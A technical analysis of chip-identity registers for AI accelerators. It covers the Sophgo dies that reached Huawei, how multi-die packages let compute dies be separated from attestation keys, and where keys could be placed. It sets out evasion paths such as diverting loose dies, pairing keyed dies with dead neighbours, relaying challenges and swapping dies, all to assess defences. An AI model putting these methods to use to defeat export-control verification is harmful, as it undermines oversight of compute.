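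Real losses can be larger. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cites industry sources who said that about 75% of Ascend 910Cs survive packaging. That figure is for new dies. Dies from a finished package would first have to survive removal. If each did so with probability $r$, at most $0.75\,r^2$ of the pairs would end up in a working package. For an illustrative $r = 0.5$, that is 19%.

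### Before, during and after assembly

Makers assemble a package from the finest joints to the coarsest, so the joints that are hardest to undo come first. Before the first joint is made, the dies are loose. A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, produces the dies on round wafers, which are then cut up. CSIS estimates that one wafer holds roughly 80 dies of the size used in Huawei's Ascend line. A standard box of 25 wafers would then hold about 2,000 dies, before subtracting the defective ones. That is enough compute dies for a thousand two-die accelerators, in a box that one person can carry. The finished machines would fill many racks.

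Foundries often don't know where their dies end up. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest foundry, makes the dies for NVIDIA's and AMD's accelerators. TSMC said in its annual report that its position in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses the final products (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips*, 2025). A register of finished packages can't help at this stage either, because unpackaged dies aren't in it yet.

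During assembly, a packaging house decides which dies go into each package. Sometimes the dies differ in design as well as origin. TechInsights' *NVIDIA GB10 Superchip (from DGX Spark) Advanced Packaging (Chiplet) Analysis* (2025) describes a package that joins one die containing the CPU and memory system to another containing the Blackwell GPU cores. For an H100, the packaging house picks one logic die, and that die carries its own key. For an MI300X, it picks 12, and at most a few of them affect the identity. After assembly, the packaging house probably has the best record of which dies went into which package, unless the dies can report on each other.

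An inspector can check the packager's books with a simple balance:

$$\text{dies received} = \text{dies in good packages} + \text{dies in scrap} + \text{dies in stock}.$$

The scrap term is the hardest to verify. At the yield CSIS reports, a packager who used 2 million dies in pairs would finish 750,000 good packages and have 500,000 dies in failed ones. An inspector who accepts the scrap figure without seeing the scrap can't tell whether those 500,000 dies were ruined or are missing.

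After sealing, a swap means going back through the epoxy and moulding, and each attempt risks a valuable part. The register covers parts only from this stage, when a swap is least likely. The two earlier stages may well matter more for multi-die products, because a swap there damages nothing, a single shipment can involve thousands of dies, and the packager has to choose neighbours for each die anyway.

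### How US export rules treat loose dies

US export rules already treat foundries and packagers as a control point. Under the Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025, they must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025) lists three ways out of the licence requirement:

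- An approved or authorized designer attests that the chip falls below the performance threshold.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (which include China), and verifies the transistor count of the final chip.
- An approved packaging company does the packaging and verifies the count.

Counting transistors in the final chip makes sense for multi-die products, because two dies that are each below a limit may exceed it together. But the count doesn't help establish identity, because a package has the same number of transistors whichever die of a given model goes into it.

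In August 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Department that it had become unclear whether foundries could export unpackaged advanced dies to unapproved designers outside China without these checks (House Select Committee on China, 2026). The doubt arose because the department had stopped enforcing a related rule. A new rule, which took effect on 19 November, formally rescinds the related rule and leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption for designers in places where advanced chips need a licence (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). Because these routes depend on where the designer is, or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, a 2026 summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster), a front company has good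 reason to hide its parent.

### The Sophgo dies

The concern about loose dies comes from a case involving Huawei. The company is on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist, and since 2020 US rules have barred TSMC from making advanced chips for it. In October 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights found TSMC silicon in Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator. The dies matched a design that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain.

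Estimates of the number of dies differ:

- **More than 2 million:** government officials gave this figure to CSIS, which adds "if true" when it works out how many accelerators the dies could make.
- **Nearly 3 million:** this is an estimate by Lennart Heim, then at the research organization RAND, in the South China Morning Post's *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine*. Heim counted chips that matched Sophgo's design and "likely ended up with Huawei".
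- **More than 2.9 million:** this comes from Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis.

SemiAnalysis's *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* values the wafers at about $500 million. At 80 dies per wafer, 2.9 million dies need at least 36,000 wafers, so the value is at most about $14,000 per wafer. That price is plausible for this generation of chips, so SemiAnalysis's two figures are consistent. The lower count is still possible, because no outsider knows how many dies were defective.

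Each 910C contains two of these dies and each 910B contains one. Two million dies would make a million 910Cs before packaging losses and 750,000 after them. With the same loss rate, 2.9 million dies would make about 1.1 million. Patel and colleagues call the stock a "die bank" and say it supplied Huawei through 2024 and 2025. In September 2025 they expected it to run out within nine months. Moolenaar's letter dates the diversion to 2023 and 2024, so some dies were apparently stored for a year or more before being packaged.

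It is less certain where the packaging took place. TrendForce's *Huawei’s Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024) cites unnamed industry sources who said a third party ordered the chips and shipped them to China, where somebody split and packaged them as AI processors. "Split" presumably means cutting up wafers rather than taking apart finished packages.

The estimates go further than the official record. In October 2024, TSMC told US and Taiwanese authorities that one type of chip "might have been diverted to a restricted entity", according to its annual report, as quoted in Wccftech's *TSMC Confirms It Notified US About Shipping Chip To Banned Company* (2025). At about the same time, it halted shipments to a client, according to the Taipei Times (2025). In January 2025, the Commerce Department put Sophgo on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and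 Security's notice, *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), gives a "risk of diversion to Huawei" among the reasons but does not state that a diversion had occurred or give a quantity. Sophgo has denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei, according to techpartner.news' *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor*.

Members of Congress have gone further: Moolenaar's letter states as fact that Huawei obtained "millions" of dies through Sophgo, but its footnotes lead back to SemiAnalysis, so it isn't independent confirmation. A 2026 letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website says "potentially millions". SemiAnalysis wrote in 2025 that TSMC was being fined $1 billion, but Moolenaar called the penalty "potential" in August 2026.

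The physical evidence is better. SemiAnalysis reports that the US government, TechInsights and others have obtained 910Bs and 910Cs, all of which contained TSMC dies. In a December letter, the House Select Committee on China (2025) also cites a TechInsights examination that traced the 910C's critical parts to TSMC and the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix. The claim that TSMC dies reached Huawei in large numbers is about as well established as it could be without a court case, though the exact number is not known.

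### What the case demonstrates

Loose dies can leave the supply chain under a false customer's name, be stored, and later be made into working two-die accelerators somewhere else. This happened in the Sophgo case, on a scale of hundreds of thousands of packages. It did not count as a transplant, because the dies were not listed in any register and left behind no identity that could be used to account for them.

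Huawei also had an advantage that someone diverting NVIDIA's dies would lack. It had designed the silicon, so it knew where every bump went and controlled the firmware. Someone with loose Blackwell dies would need a matching interposer and substrate, and NVIDIA's signed firmware would have to accept the assembled package. A state could perhaps copy the packaging, but the firmware may be the bigger obstacle.

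Most of what the case demonstrates isn't specific to multi-die packages, so it is weak evidence that they open paths that monolithic chips lacked. The same die went into the 910B, which has only one compute die, and a front company could order monolithic dies in the same way.

Multi-die packages make it possible to separate the compute from the identity, which can't be done in an H100. With two dies, a dishonest packager could in principle pair the die that answers attestation requests with a defective one and keep the good second die. The register would list a complete accelerator, and the attestation evidence for a Blackwell has no field that would show the substitution. Whether such a package would start isn't public. A lawful buyer would notice the missing performance, but a complicit buyer would have no reason to report it.

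The claim therefore has three parts of very different standing:

| Path | Specific to multi-die packages? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Divert loose dies and package them elsewhere | no | demonstrated, in the Sophgo case |
| Pair an answering die with the wrong neighbour during assembly | yes | conceivable; no public case |
| Swap a compute die in a sealed package | yes, if the key is to stay behind | conceivable; no public case, and physically hard |

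The closest reported case to the last path involves memory. Notebookcheck relays reports of people desoldering HBM from loosely packaged products. Analysts also regularly open accelerators, but the dies they photograph don't need to work afterwards.

### A state with packages to spare

Gu and colleagues exclude opening the package from their threat model. They describe removing the casing to probe the internal wiring or memory as technically challenging and likely to damage the silicon permanently. They say this to define the scope of their study, and they report no attempt to open a package. They were also thinking more about probing than about removing a working die. Customers in confidential computing mostly fear a cloud operator, who would lose an expensive GPU with each failed attempt.

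A state that needs only one success, such as copying the key out of a single chip, may be willing to destroy a hundred packages to get it. A register that has to withstand a state therefore can't rely on a threat model that excludes this attack.

Moving compute in bulk is different, because both halves of each package have to work after they are separated. Suppose the removed die still computes half the time, the remaining part still responds half the time, and the two outcomes are independent. These odds are invented and probably too high. A quarter of the attempts would then succeed, so a state would have to open 40,000 two-die packages to get 10,000 hidden compute dies. It could afford the packages, but would have more trouble explaining why 20,000 registered accelerators had stopped responding.

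The physical difficulty of transplanting a die protects a register better against bulk transplants than against a single expensive attack, provided that somebody investigates when devices stop responding. It gives no protection before the package is sealed, when a state could obtain dies that were never in a package, as Huawei apparently did.

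## Placing the key on the compute dies

A transplant moves the compute elsewhere but leaves the identity at the registered site. The most direct defence is to put the key on the compute die, so anyone who takes the compute also takes the identity. An H100 already works this way. With two or more compute dies, the protection depends on how many of them have a key and what the verifier requires from each die.

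Buyers of smuggled accelerators are paying for computation, so a register ought to track the dies that do it. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports prices of up to $3.4 million per server, five to six times the US level. If such a server has NVIDIA's standard eight packages, that is about $425,000 per package, or a little over $210,000 per compute die. That figure includes the die's share of the memory and the rest of the machine. A loose die would sell for much less, because somebody would still have to package it.

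*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes processors on the AI chip as especially promising for enforcing rules, because they have direct access to the chip's state and sharing a die makes them harder to tamper with. Both advantages apply only to the die that holds the processor. A security processor on one die of a two-die Blackwell GPU can observe the other die only through the link between them.

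*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that an attacker might exploit an accelerator's interfaces, taking it apart and reassembling it while leaving every chip intact. It cites 2023 reports of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for data-centre use. Those lines reworked whole cards, so the reports are little evidence that anyone can do the same with dies.

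### Primary-die, per-die and combined-key designs

Call the two compute dies of a package A and B. A designer can give them keys in three ways:

- **Primary-die:** die A has the only active key and answers for the whole package.
- **Per-die:** A and B have independent keys, and the verifier challenges both.
- **Combined-key:** each die has a secret, and the package derives a single key from both, $K = F(s_A, s_B)$.

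Suppose someone removes die B. In all three designs, B passes the compute test in principle, since it could compute again in a new package if the firmware will start it there. The designs differ in the answer test.

If the primary die, A, holds the key, it still authenticates as the registered device after someone removes B, provided that A can start without B or with a different die in B's place. If B also runs elsewhere, the transplant has succeeded.

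If each compute die holds its own key and the owner moves die B to another site, die A still answers a challenge but B's key is missing. The verifier will detect this only if the register lists both keys and the verifier requires both answers. The owner could also forward B's challenge to its new location, where B would sign it correctly, so a timing check would have to reveal the extra distance. Per-die keys identify each compute die wherever it goes, but they don't prove that A and B are still in one package. This is acceptable for a register of compute, which mainly has to record where each die is.

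A combined-key package stops responding as soon as either secret is missing, because neither half can produce $K$ alone. The removal is therefore detectable even if B computes somewhere else.

The British chip designer Arm has published a worked example of a combined key. Arm's *Runtime Security Engine* describes a root of trust for systems with several chips, each with its own copy of the engine and its own unique key. The chips agree on a shared system key at start-up:

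1. Each engine generates random data and sends it to the others over a side channel, because the main link between the chips isn't running yet.
2. Each combines this data with a group key that the factory has put in all of them. The result is a session key, and an engine with the wrong group key gets a different one and can't take part.
3. The engines exchange seeds, one from each chip, encrypted with the session key.
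4. Each engine derives the system key from the full set of seeds.

Arm recommends that one engine collect the data and distribute it to the rest. That engine has to wait for every seed before sending out the set, or the chips will derive different keys. Replacing a chip changes one seed and therefore the system key.

However, Arm currently uses the system key only for protected storage. The seeds for its attestation keys come from the group key, which many devices share. If someone replaced a chip with another from the same group, the stored data should become unreadable, but the attestation keys could stay the same. To create a combined identity, a maker would have to derive the signing key from $K$ as well.

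The design also sends secrets between dies, and the group key is the only secret input to the encryption that protects them. Extracting the group key from one chip would weaken that encryption in every other chip in the group. If each die has its own key, no secret has to leave its die.

### The arithmetic for 1,000 packages

If 1,000 B300 packages have one key each, a register holds 1,000 identities for 2,000 compute dies. Half the dies are uncovered unless something binds die B, which has no key, to die A, which does. NVIDIA rates a B300 at 15 petaFLOPS, or 15 million billion operations a second, in its four-bit number format, so the 1,000 uncovered dies total 7.5 exaFLOPS, as much as 500 intact packages.

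Now suppose that 100 of the packages lose die B, and that A can start without it unless the design prevents this.

| Design | Registered identities | Correct answers afterwards | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary-die, B not bound to A | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 of 2 |
| Primary-die, A signs only if it recognizes B | 1,000 | 900 | 2 of 2 |
| Per-die, both answers required | 2,000 | 1,900 | 2 of 2 |
| Combined-key | 1,000 | 900 | 2 of 2 |

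A second key doubles the number of entries, but the register then shows exactly which dies are missing. Binding or combining keeps one entry per package, but if a package doesn't respond, either die could be missing or the package could have a fault.

On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of GPUs for export-control audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA does not break this figure down by generation, but if half of the GPUs were dual-die packages with one unbound key each, about 50,000 compute dies would have no identity evidence of their own.

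### What a performance check would find

A verifier could also test whether the package computes as fast as it should, using NVIDIA's figures for the full B300 design as the baseline. The third column below halves those figures, assuming that each die contributes equally and that the package can start with only one die. A streaming multiprocessor is one of the repeated blocks that do the arithmetic.

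| Measure | Intact B300 | B missing or dead | B replaced by a working die of the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming multiprocessors | 160 | 80 | 160 |
| Four-bit arithmetic | 15 petaFLOPS | 7.5 petaFLOPS | 15 petaFLOPS |
| Memory | 288 GB | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s |

A performance check would easily reveal a missing die, because every figure would halve at once. Makers often switch off a few faulty blocks in the parts they sell, but that doesn't cause such a uniform drop. The check wouldn't detect a good substitute die, so coverage stays at 1 of 2 dies.

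But a smuggler gains almost nothing from a swap that a performance check can't detect, because replacing a working die with an equally good one puts as much compute into the site as it takes out. The smuggler gains compute when the die left behind is worse than the one removed, and then the package runs slowly. So for counting compute, one key and a trustworthy performance check might be nearly as good as two keys, though they would be much worse for tracing a particular die.

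The check is hard to make trustworthy because the owner controls the host computer and could run the test on another machine. A legitimate setting can also look like a missing die. NVIDIA lets an operator divide a B300 into two instances with 140 GB each, close to the 144 GB of a package missing one die. The verifier has to test the whole GPU and know which model it registered, in case the maker also sells a version with one die.

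### Why identical dies favour this placement

A maker who uses two copies of one die design pays for one set of lithography masks and can use any good die as A or B, without having to decide which before the wafer leaves the foundry. Everything A needs to start the package is therefore also on B, including the boot code, the fuses and the signing block. Each die must be able to boot alone because any of them might have to boot first.

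NVIDIA's Foundation Security Processor starts as soon as the power comes on, according to the Linux kernel documentation. If both dies of a B200 have one, B needs a setting that marks it as the second die. This could be a fuse on B or a strap, which is a contact that the package wiring ties to a fixed voltage. With a strap, a die's position in the package determines its role.

The choice between a fuse and a strap matters if someone moves a die to another package. A die made secondary by a fuse stays secondary in any package, and its firmware can prevent it from starting without a primary. With a strap, a die removed from position B could become the primary die in another package and respond there with its own key. NVIDIA hasn't said whether it uses either method.

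### Were single-die Blackwells sold?

A data-centre Blackwell with only one compute die would be useful evidence, since it would have to boot and attest without a second one. Reports have named several such products, but there is no public evidence that NVIDIA sold any of them in volume.

The earliest was the B200A. Patel, Chu and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked*, reported that NVIDIA would build the B200A and a Chinese version, the B20, around a single die with four HBM stacks. They described this die, the B102, as a separate monolithic design. The original Blackwell die devotes much of its edge to links that a chip working alone wouldn't need. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo later reported that NVIDIA had discontinued the B200A and given single-die versions of the B300 low priority, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly prioritizing dual-die Blackwell GPUs with CoWoS-L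 packaging*.

The B30A, a reduced Blackwell chip for China, came closest to sale. Fortune (2025) relayed reports that it ran at about half the speed of a B300. Adamson, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, wrote that it reportedly had one die and four HBM stacks, which they thought plausible because NVIDIA would need to change little in its existing designs. They called the specifications speculative and noted that NVIDIA could instead disable cores in a full B200 or B300. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA's B30A 'Blackwell' Chip For China Rumored to Feature Dual-Die Design*, cited a brokerage's analysis that pointed to two dies.

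In November 2025 the White House told other agencies that it would not permit sales of the B30A to China, according to a report in The Information cited in Reuters' *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025). NVIDIA had by then given samples to several Chinese customers. It did get licences to sell the older H200 there, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China* (2026) reported in March. NVIDIA writes that "all NVIDIA Blackwell products" have two dies. That can't include its consumer chips, but it is consistent with no single-die data-centre version having reached the market.

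The B30A samples are weak evidence that each B300 die has its own root of trust. If the samples used one ordinary B300 die, that die could boot alone, and so could its partner if the two are identical. But the samples may have used a separate design, as was planned for the B200A, and there is little evidence that the two dies are identical. Even if they are, NVIDIA may never have written a key into the second die's fuses.

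A single-die product would also make transplants easier in one respect. Its maker would have developed a package and signed firmware for one die working alone, and someone with a removed die of the same design would need a very similar package and firmware.

### What it costs

The silicon area needed is the smallest drawback of putting the key on the compute dies. A complete root of trust needs more than fuses. Arm's includes a small processor, working memory, fixed boot code, one-time memory, a key manager and a cryptographic accelerator. The keys take up little room. Trusted Firmware-M's *RSE key management*, the documentation for the open-source firmware that runs on Arm's engine, allows for at most eight hardware keys of 256 bits, or 2,048 bits in all. If the whole block had 10 million transistors, an invented but plausible figure, it would account for about 0.01% of the 104 billion on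 each Blackwell die. If the dies are identical, the maker has already paid for the block on the second one.

Compute dies use the most expensive silicon in the package, and the cost of putting a key on each one rises with their number. An MI300X has eight compute dies (XCDs), so per-die keys would give 1,000 packages 8,000 identities, while a single key on one XCD would cover only one of the eight dies. Each additional identity also needs its own certificates. Under NVIDIA's current scheme, a second die would need two more certificates and would share the three above them in the chain with the first die.

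Yield is a larger concern. Suppose that the key block fails on one die in 1,000, independently of everything else. In the primary-die design, a packager who knows which blocks work can put a die with a bad block in position B. The per-die and combined-key designs need every block to work, so the share of packages affected is

$$1 - 0.999^N,$$

which is 0.2% for two dies and 0.8% for eight. If the maker tests the blocks before assembly, each failure costs one die. If not, it may cost a package.

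Keys can also fail later. The Arm engine checks for this each time it starts by counting the zeros in its stored keys. The memory allows a 0 to become a 1 but never the reverse, so any change lowers the count. A die that fails the check has no usable key, and to a remote verifier it looks much like a removed die. In a combined-key package, one such failure leaves both dies unable to prove their identity.

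The maker must also decide what to do with the second key in a primary-die package. If the factory writes a key and a certificate for every die but only die A ever answers, each package contains a valid identity that no register lists. If die B later started up as the primary die of another package, it would pass as a genuine accelerator that nobody had reported missing. The maker can prevent this by leaving B's key fuses blank or permanently disabling the key. It can also register the key with a note that it should never answer alone, so that an unexpected answer raises an alarm.

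For two identical dies, registering and challenging both keys seems like the better choice. Both dies probably already have the necessary hardware, so the extra cost is mostly in testing and record-keeping. With eight compute dies, it is less clear that registering and challenging every key is better.

### Security blocks throughout the die

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading security much more widely, with thousands of small blocks among the arithmetic circuits of each chip. The blocks control permission to compute and don't prove identity. Each one works independently:

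1. At power-on its usage allowance is zero, and it blocks a small but essential operation, such as routing data left or right.
2. It generates a random 128-bit nonce, which the owner passes to an authorizer.
3. The authorizer signs a licence for that nonce, and the block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuitry.
4. A valid licence raises the allowance. Each operation lowers it by one, and at zero the block stops the operation again.

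Petrie argues that this reverses the defender's usual disadvantage. An attacker facing one root of trust has to defeat it only once, but here they would have to defeat thousands of blocks without damaging the logic beside them, because a few broken paths would corrupt the whole computation.

The area is modest. A compact signature circuit needs about 9,000 gates, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would have 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the transistors in an H100. Putting ten thousand blocks on each Blackwell die would use about 0.4% of that die's transistors.

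Such blocks would work against a transplant through the compute test. A removed die would power up with no allowance and do nothing useful until somebody licensed it, and this would be true of both A and B. In the main design, though, the nonces are random and every block can use the same public key, so a request doesn't show which die sent it. An authorizer who only counted requests might license a die that had left the site. One of Petrie's variants builds the nonce from a unique block number and a counter, so each request would carry its block's number. Another gives blocks secret keys, which could identify them more strongly but would also give an attacker something to extract. A register would need one of these variants, or an ordinary identity key alongside the blocks.

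*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies redundancy as the proposal's strength and physical exposure as its weakness, since the blocks are spread over the chip with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. On exposure, Petrie argues that the features of current chips are finer than most circuit-editing tools can resolve, and that placing security transistors beside essential ones makes any edit risky. This is a reasonable argument that chips would be hard to unlock in bulk, and Petrie's main aim is to stop a covert billion-dollar project from unlocking 10,000 or more. The argument is less reassuring against a state, which Petrie treats as the more ambitious case.

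The proposal has not been prototyped. Somebody would have to audit the layout to confirm that no useful path bypasses the blocks, and a flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate work. Petrie estimates that the nonces total about 10 kilobytes, which operators of isolated data centres may not want to send out. That figure fits roughly a thousand blocks at 16 bytes each, and 10,000 blocks would produce 160 kilobytes. New accelerators also take years to design and longer to replace old ones, so the blocks would not help with the Blackwells already in use.

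## Placing the key on the I/O die, the base die or the substrate

If every compute die must prove its own identity, an MI300X needs eight keys. A designer can use fewer by putting the key on a part the compute dies share: the I/O die that connects them to the outside, a base die under them, or a chip on the substrate. Each option separates the key from the silicon that computes, and whether that matters depends on how the two are joined and whether the part with the key checks the dies around it.

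### The I/O die as gatekeeper

AMD's EPYC server processors show why an I/O die is an attractive place for a root of trust. In the second generation, up to eight compute dies surround a single I/O die, which connects them to each other, to main memory and to 128 external lanes. *Memory Performance of AMD EPYC Rome and Intel Cascade Lake SP Server* (2022) reports that even the two groups of cores on one compute die have no direct link, so traffic between them goes through the I/O die. A security processor on the I/O die can start first, check each compute die before that die runs anything, and deny memory access to any it doesn't recognize.

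The silicon can also be cheaper. Memory controllers and external links gain little from smaller transistors, so AMD made this I/O die in a 14-nanometre process and the compute dies in a 7-nanometre one. AMD said in its slides in the 2021 conference proceedings of IMAPS, a packaging society, that the older process lowered the product's fixed cost. The gap had narrowed by the fourth generation, which has a 6-nanometre I/O die and 5-nanometre compute dies, according to TechInsights' *AMD EPYC 9654 100-000000789 Genoa Server TSMC N6 FinFET Process Digital Floorplan*.

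A key on a die made with an older process may be more exposed to circuit editing. Petrie argues that current chips have features too fine for most circuit-editing tools, but this argument is weaker for a root of trust in 14-nanometre silicon, which has larger features.

### How EPYC went from four security processors to one

The first generation of EPYC had no I/O die. Its package held four copies of one die. Each copy had eight cores, two memory channels and 32 external lanes, according to AMD designers quoted by The Next Platform. The die's design included AMD's security block, the AMD Secure Processor (formerly the Platform Security Processor, or PSP), so each package almost certainly had four.

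The count of four is inferred from the four identical dies, but other evidence fits it. In *All you ever wanted to know about the AMD Platform Security Processor*, Buhren and Eichner present an emulator they built for the PSP. The boot messages they captured refer to a "master" that obtains the boot mode and passes it to all "slaves". Their list of remaining work includes support for "multiple CCDs/PSPs" (CCD is AMD's term for a CPU compute die).

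The Linux driver, Lendacky and Hook's *AMD Secure Processor device driver*, also allows for several security processors. It compares their addresses on the PCI bus, broadly prefers the lowest, and treats that processor as the master. The choice depends on a processor's location, not its key. A server with two EPYC packages would also present several processors, so the driver doesn't show how many are in each package. It is still a working precedent for one possible arrangement in a Blackwell, in which every die has security hardware but software deals with only one.

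From the second generation of EPYC on, the evidence best supports a single security processor on the I/O die. AMD (2024) describes chiplet products as built around a central "anchor" chiplet, which manages power, handles errors and serves as the root of trust for the whole package. The I/O die is the obvious anchor in an EPYC, and the 9005 series keeps the layout of compute dies around a central I/O die. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's confidential computing, describes one security processor that boots before the ordinary cores and signs attestation reports with a key derived from fuses. It places this processor on "the AMD CPU die", without specifying which die that is in a package with several. AMD also runs a service that supplies one certificate per physical chip, which suggests a single signer. The evidence for the I/O die is moderate because none of these documents explicitly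 places the security processor there.

AMD was probably not trying to avoid duplicating the security processor, since three spare ones would have taken up only a small part of the extra silicon in its first-generation design. The four dies measured 213 square millimetres each, or 852 in total, which was about 10% (roughly 77 square millimetres) more than a hypothetical single die would have needed. According to 3D InCites, the extra area went on links between dies, redundant logic and other additions, and the four dies together still cost 41% less than AMD's estimate for the single die.

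Moving the key to an I/O die changed which compute dies the identity could cover. If the master die in a first-generation package signed with its own key, replacing that die changed the identity, so the identity covered at least one of the four compute dies. With the key on an I/O die, the identity covers none of the eight compute dies unless the I/O die checks them. AMD had no particular reason to object to this, since confidential computing isn't meant to detect a die swapped for another of the same model.

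### What the I/O die can and can't vouch for

If someone removes a compute die from a package whose key is on the I/O die, the key is still there and the package may well still start. According to AMD's slides, EPYC gets cheaper at lower core counts because AMD leaves compute dies out, with versions from 64 cores down to 16. At eight cores per die, the same I/O die has to work with anywhere from eight compute dies to two. AMD could fix the number for each product with a fuse. If it doesn't, a 64-core package that has lost six compute dies looks the same to the I/O die as a 16-core model.

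The removed die also passes the compute test, but only with another I/O die that accepts it, because it has no memory controllers or outside links.

The best argument for this placement is that some compute dies depend on the I/O die. Each Blackwell compute die has its own memory controllers, but an EPYC compute die or an XCD can do nothing useful alone. If the maker accounts for every I/O die it produces and gives each one a key, these dependent compute dies can run only when connected to an I/O die whose key the maker knows. A smuggler with loose compute dies would also need I/O dies. The register would in effect count the places where compute dies can run, but it would not record which compute dies are in them.

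How much it helps to put the key on the I/O die depends on how well the maker guards those dies. They also leave the foundry as loose silicon, and someone could divert them by using a false customer's name, as happened with the Sophgo dies. A state might also design a substitute I/O die, but it would have to reproduce AMD's links between dies and get past any firmware check on the compute side.

### Coverage in an MI300X

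The 1,000 MI300X packages in this example contain 8,000 XCDs on 4,000 AIDs. AMD's driver uses the serial number of AID 0 as the serial number of the whole package, so a register that lists packages by that number has 1,000 entries.

Suppose a dishonest packager fits each package with four good XCDs and four dead ones, and the packages still start. All 1,000 numbers remain correct, and coverage is 0 of 8. The packager has kept 4,000 good XCDs, enough for 500 full packages.

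To use the 4,000 XCDs, though, the packager needs 2,000 more AIDs. It could also take these from registered packages unnoticed, by leaving AID 0 in place and replacing the other three. Recording all four AID numbers in the register would expose the replacements and require no extra hardware. Lazar's code shows that the firmware already reports those numbers, along with the number of every XCD.

The numbers still pass through a host that the owner controls. A register that has to withstand the owner therefore needs AID 0, or whichever die holds the key, to sign the list:

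$$s = \mathrm{Sign}(\text{private key},\; n \,\|\, m \,\|\, a_0 \ldots a_3 \,\|\, x_0 \ldots x_7),$$

where $n$ is the nonce, $m$ the firmware measurements, $a_i$ the AID numbers and $x_i$ the XCD numbers. Twelve numbers of 64 bits come to 96 bytes, which is a trivial addition to a report.

| What the register relies on | Coverage with an honest host | Coverage if the owner falsifies the host's report |
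|---|---|---|
| AID 0's serial number | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| AID and XCD serial numbers, unsigned | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| AID and XCD serial numbers, signed inside the package | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8, if no XCD can report another's number |

The condition in the last row matters because an XCD's serial number is a readable number, and the signature proves only that the signing die received it. A genuine XCD with its number in fuses can't easily report a different one, but altered firmware might, which is a reason for the signing die to read the fuses itself and include the firmware in its measurements. A stronger design would give each XCD a secret and have it answer a challenge from the AID. AMD's description of its chiplet architecture allows for this, since individual chiplets can handle their own identification and attestation alongside the anchor. The description doesn't cover whether the XCDs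 in an MI300X do.

### Keys underneath the compute

EPYC's compute dies lie beside the I/O die and connect to it through solder and the substrate. An AID in an MI300X does much the same job as that I/O die but lies underneath its XCDs, and copper bonds connect them. Once AMD has made those bonds, separating an XCD from its AID is about as impractical as cutting an H100's die into two working halves.

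A single key on AID 0 wastes most of this advantage because it stays attached to only two of the eight XCDs. A key on every AID would use all of it. Someone could still try to separate the package into quarters at the microbumps, but each quarter would keep its AID, two XCDs and a key. A removed quarter might compute in a new package, but the old package could then return only three of the four responses, and a verifier that required all four would detect the removal.

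This needs far fewer keys than putting one on every compute die. For 1,000 packages:

| Generation | Keys on every XCD | Keys on every AID |
|---|---|---|
| MI300X (four AIDs) | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| MI350 (two AIDs) | 8,000 | 2,000 |

The weak point is before bonding, when a packager can still put any XCD on any AID. By a strict measure, coverage is 0 of 8 even with four keys, because a package built with other XCDs of the same model would produce identical responses. A maker can mostly fix this by issuing the certificates only after bonding. The XCDs on an AID at that point become the registered ones, and nobody has a practical way to change them afterwards. The packager could still bond dead XCDs to a good AID, so the maker would have to test the finished stack before certifying it.

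A drawback of issuing the certificate late is that if the key block on an AID turns out to be faulty after bonding, the maker loses two XCDs as well as the AID. The maker would therefore want to test the key block on the bare AID and again on the stack.

In a package with copper-bonded base dies, putting a key on each base die looks better than putting one on each compute die. The key is tied to the compute almost as closely, and the silicon it uses is a little cheaper.

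### An active interposer as root of trust

*2.5D Root of Trust* (Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues, 2020) takes the base-die idea further. It describes a computer built from chiplets that its designer doesn't trust at all, with a single active interposer beneath them that enforces security rules on them. An active interposer contains transistors as well as the wiring found in an ordinary one.

They assumed that every chiplet might contain a malicious circuit. The chiplets may come from anywhere, but a trusted factory makes the interposer, and an older process is good enough for it. Since every message between chiplets has to pass through the interposer, the security hardware there can check all of them:

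1. A chiplet sends a request to read or write shared memory.
2. The port where the chiplet is attached adds an identifier to the request. The port is part of the interposer, so the chiplet can't change the identifier.
3. A monitor in front of the memory compares the request with a list of permitted address ranges and restricted data.
4. If no rule permits the request, the monitor drops it, returns an error and alerts a trusted processor in the interposer.

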